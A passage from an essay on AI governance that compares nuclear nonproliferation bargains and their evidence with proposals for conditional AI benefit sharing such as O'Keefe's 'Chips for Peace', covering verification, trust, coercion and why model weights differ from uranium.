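| American intelligence assessments that underestimated a weapons programme | 14.8% | 51.5% |
| Years under American sanctions, among countries seeking a bomb | 29% | 8.9% |

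Countries with reactors also tend to be richer and more industrial, so the first row alone does not show that energy programmes lead countries to seek weapons. After allowing for these differences, Miller estimated that an energy programme raised the odds of seeking a bomb by a factor of 1.4, compared with 7.24 for industrial capacity. The estimated effect of an energy programme was negative in seven of nine versions of the analysis and not clearly different from zero in any of them. Between 1945 and 2009, 28 countries had energy programmes and did not pursue weapons. Argentina was the only country where a power reactor operated before a weapons programme began, and scholars dispute whether Argentina ever wanted a bomb.

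Miller acknowledges that the study covers too few programmes to rule out a moderate effect, so it is mainly evidence against a strong link. It also deliberately excludes research reactors, one of which produced India's plutonium. The studies are therefore compatible. Power stations seem to have added little danger, while training and research equipment may have added more.

### How dependence restrained the recipients

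A nuclear energy programme makes a bomb technically easier to build, but Miller argues that it also creates two political obstacles. Foreign intelligence agencies know which sites and scientists to watch, and a country that relies on imported fuel has more to lose from sanctions. Only 12 countries make fuel rods for the most common type of reactor, while 31 countries run nuclear power stations.

In 1977, for example, Taiwanese officials discussed how to respond to American pressure over their nuclear work. Most said that Taiwan had to give in, because it expected nuclear power to supply half its electricity and the United States controlled the fuel. South Korea faced a similar threat from the United States and Canada. Both countries gave up their weapons programmes in the late 1970s, partly because they also feared losing American military protection.

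Countries that wanted to hide work on a bomb often did better without an energy programme. Israel and North Korea built reactors in secret, and Iraq developed enrichment while American analysts were waiting for it to buy a power reactor. Watching countries with energy programmes more closely also produced false alarms. American assessments overestimated progress towards a bomb in 48.1% of cases for countries with energy programmes, compared with 15.2% for countries without them. Both figures come from only 60 declassified assessments, which may not be typical.

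Threatening sanctions works only if the supplier will impose them and will lift them once the customer complies. The United States waived its sanctions on India and Pakistan when it had other priorities. South Africa's leaders believed that sanctions would continue because of apartheid whatever they did about the bomb, so they had little reason to give it up. American influence has since declined along with the US share of the reactor market, which Russia now dominates.

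For AI, Miller's findings support giving help that the recipient needs to keep receiving. A provider can end hosted access, as a supplier can end a fuel contract, but a downloaded model stays with the recipient, like the plutonium that India kept.

### Reactors, training and medical isotopes

Nuclear aid ranges from equipment for making bomb material to hospital supplies. Bernstein and Gerami (2012) write in *Proliferation Risks of Civilian Nuclear Power Programs* that power plants themselves are not a high risk, because it is difficult to make weapons material from reactor fuel. The main danger is that a state will get material, technology and expertise for weapons from the wider fuel cycle.

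Medical isotopes bring mainly benefits. For many hospital scans, doctors inject a small amount of technetium-99m, a radioactive substance, and follow it through the body with a camera. It loses half its radioactivity every six hours, but a hospital can get it through regular deliveries without owning a reactor. Nobody can make a nuclear bomb from it. Technetium-99m is a product of nuclear technology, just as a new medicine can be a product of AI.

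Some medical equipment still needs checking. Hospitals use a machine called a lithotripter to break up kidney stones, and Fuhrmann notes that its high-precision electronic switch can also detonate a nuclear weapon. In 1998 Iraq, under a United Nations embargo that allowed medical imports, bought several lithotripters and ordered 120 extra switches as "spare parts". Germany authorised the export of the machines, but the spare switches never arrived. Preventing the misuse only required asking why a few machines needed so many spares, so Iraqi patients could still be treated.

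Training is harder to classify, because the risk depends on what is taught. A course in reading medical scans adds little to a weapons programme, but a course in reactor physics may add a lot. There is much the same difference between training people to use a medical AI system and training them to build leading models.

### Chips for Peace

Cullen O'Keefe's *Chips for Peace* (2024) applies the nuclear bargain to AI. The United States and its democratic allies would form the core of a group of countries with three commitments. Each member would regulate the most advanced AI within its borders to prevent catastrophes. Members that gain most from AI would share the benefits, especially with the Global South. All members would try to stop non-members from developing or acquiring high-risk systems.

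The leading states would accept safety rules at home and give recipients cash or services, such as cheap access to models, help in adapting them to local needs, computing power to run them, or training. O'Keefe wants recipients to take the lead in deciding what to ask for, because their needs differ. In return, recipients would adopt the safety rules and help to keep dangerous systems from spreading. Models without dangerous capabilities would stay outside the scheme.

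O'Keefe expects governments to agree on common standards and write them into national law, rather than let an international body regulate their AI companies directly. Experts from a central organisation would carry out inspections, as the IAEA does, and members would assess one another, as they do in the Financial Action Task Force, which sets standards against money laundering. Powerful members would also use their own intelligence services. Monitoring the largest users of cloud computing would help governments find developers of advanced models without burdening everyone else.

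A country that broke the rules could be expelled and lose access to leading chips and software. This is a serious threat because the United States and its allies contribute more than 90% of the value of the chip supply chain. The threat would weaken if China made enough good chips to supply other countries.

Inspectors would also need methods that do not yet work reliably. Controls built into chips might show what a customer had used the chips for, but O'Keefe warns that nobody knows how well these controls would resist a determined government. Nuclear inspections took decades to develop. Governments may also be lenient towards their own military projects and favoured companies, the ones other members would most want inspected.

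Under a more openly strategic plan, the United States would use sharing to protect its lead and gain time for safety work. Allies in the chip supply chain would get money and military protection. Rivals would get defensive technology, such as better protection against biological weapons, if they stopped the most dangerous AI development and did not steal American models. But a lead makes AI safer only if the leader slows down, and nothing in the plan guarantees that. The plan could also encourage other governments to speed up their AI programmes so that they have more to trade away.

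### Why a leading state might break its promise

Either side could cheat. O'Keefe worries that a recipient might leave the agreement and keep the chips and model weights it had received. The recipient, in turn, worries that it will give up its own programme and then lose the promised benefits.

Suppose a country values its AI programme at 100 and the leading state offers benefits worth 150 if it stops. The offer is worth accepting only if the leader is more than two-thirds likely to deliver. If the leader provides 50 of this in advance and cannot take it back, the threshold falls to one-half, because 50 + 0.5 × 100 = 100. Providing benefits in advance therefore makes a deal easier to accept, but it also gives the recipient something to keep if it cheats.

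Governments have other ways to build trust. They can begin with small, reversible steps, such as having a country pause its programme before dismantling it. Both sides can deposit money with a neutral party and lose it if they break the agreement. Inspectors can check both that members follow the safety rules and that the benefits arrive.

Such nuclear deals can go badly. In 1994 North Korea agreed to freeze its plutonium programme in return for power reactors from an American-led consortium. The consortium did not start building one until 2002 and stopped a year later. The French research institute Ifri (2024) reports that the United States now seems less trustworthy in such bargains, citing Iran, Iraq, Libya and Ukraine. Libya gave up its nuclear programme in 2003, and eight years later Western air strikes helped rebels overthrow its leader. In 2018 the United States left a nuclear agreement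 with Iran although inspectors had found that Iran was complying.

A very large lead in AI would make the problem worse. Treaties, deposits and reputation all work because a state loses something if it breaks a promise. A state whose AI gave it overwhelming wealth and military strength might no longer care about those losses. Its rivals can foresee this, so they may reject even a generous offer, and in a severe crisis they might attack its data centres before the lead became decisive. China would probably want power-sharing, such as a veto over how the leading systems are used, before giving up its own programme. A veto would help only while China could enforce it. Nobody has found a way to make a promise reliable after one side has become so much stronger.

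### The charge of coercion

A country that depends on foreign AI can see a conditional benefit as a threat. Dennis and colleagues warn that powerful states could use benefit sharing to push weaker states into policies against their own interests. Wiaterek and Snoeij expect benefit sharing to reinforce the dominance of the United States and China, and compare it to the way states compete through foreign aid. They also point to space, where most countries were left far behind despite a United Nations call to explore for the benefit of all humankind.

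Some American policy advice supports their suspicion. The think tank CNAS (2025) recommended promoting useful AI applications abroad, partly to reduce other countries' demand for their own advanced computing power. It also favoured secure data centres in the United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia, with measures to ensure that neither country overtook the United States. The American chip rule of January 2025, since abandoned, would have gone further by dividing the world into close allies with almost no restrictions, countries under arms embargoes, and a large group in between (Carnegie Endowment, 2025), whose members had not negotiated their position.

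The Non-Proliferation Treaty has the same weakness, because it lets five states keep weapons that it forbids to everyone else. Those five promised to negotiate towards disarmament but still have thousands of warheads. According to a review by the historians' forum H-Diplo/ISSF (2015), the United States and the Soviet Union colluded to stop proliferation for reasons that were not noble.

Supporters of conditional sharing can reply that countries are free to refuse, that safety rules protect them too, and that they would otherwise get less. Countries do sometimes join voluntarily. According to Jerusalem Strategic Tribune's *A Peace Etched in Silicon* (2026), Israel and Qatar, which have no diplomatic relations, both joined an American-led AI framework within 48 hours in January. But a country may join because staying out has become too damaging, and its signature does not show whether it thought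 the terms were fair.

The reply is strongest when the benefit is something a country would not otherwise have had. A country offered free access to a medical model in return for safety rules is no worse off if it refuses. Blocking a country's access to chips it could have bought, and then selling them only to members, is much closer to coercion. *Chips for Peace* does both, so the charge of coercion is partly right. Preventing a catastrophe could still justify some pressure, but only if the conditions concern that danger rather than trade or votes at the United Nations.

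O'Keefe's scheme would be fairer than the nuclear treaty in one respect, because the leading states would have to regulate their own advanced AI under the same standards. The group could reduce the unfairness further by giving poorer members a real vote on the rules and requiring independent findings before anyone loses access. It could also keep hospitals and other essential services running during a dispute. Wiaterek and Snoeij instead suggest that India could use its large market to demand better terms. Smaller countries might have to negotiate together.

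### Why weights are not like uranium

When uranium is given away or stolen, less remains, so an inspector can detect the loss by weighing what is left and checking it against the accounts. Copying a model's weights leaves the original unchanged, so a theft may leave only a record of a large transfer, if the thief has not deleted it. Even a very large model can fit on an external hard drive, so an inspector who found one copy would not know whether there were others.

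Nuclear material also has a physical barrier between civilian and military use that AI lacks. Reactor fuel containing a few per cent uranium-235 cannot produce a nuclear explosion unless someone enriches it further in a specialised plant. A general-purpose model may need no such conversion, because the same weights can be used to repair a program or attack it.

O'Keefe compares uranium with chips instead, because the United States and its allies can keep chips and data centres from countries that break the rules. But he concedes that chips have far more harmless uses than highly enriched uranium, so a strict limit on them would block much more useful work. Limiting chips also controls the building of leading models better than the use of finished ones, and it becomes less effective as costs fall.

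A single defector can also spread a dangerous AI model more widely than a nuclear weapon. A country that breaks its nuclear promises gets a weapon for itself, but its neighbours still have to build or buy their own. If a company publishes a dangerous model, anyone can download it, including people in countries that kept the bargain. Those countries would then have given up a capability available to everyone, and the threat of expulsion would no longer keep that model out of their hands.
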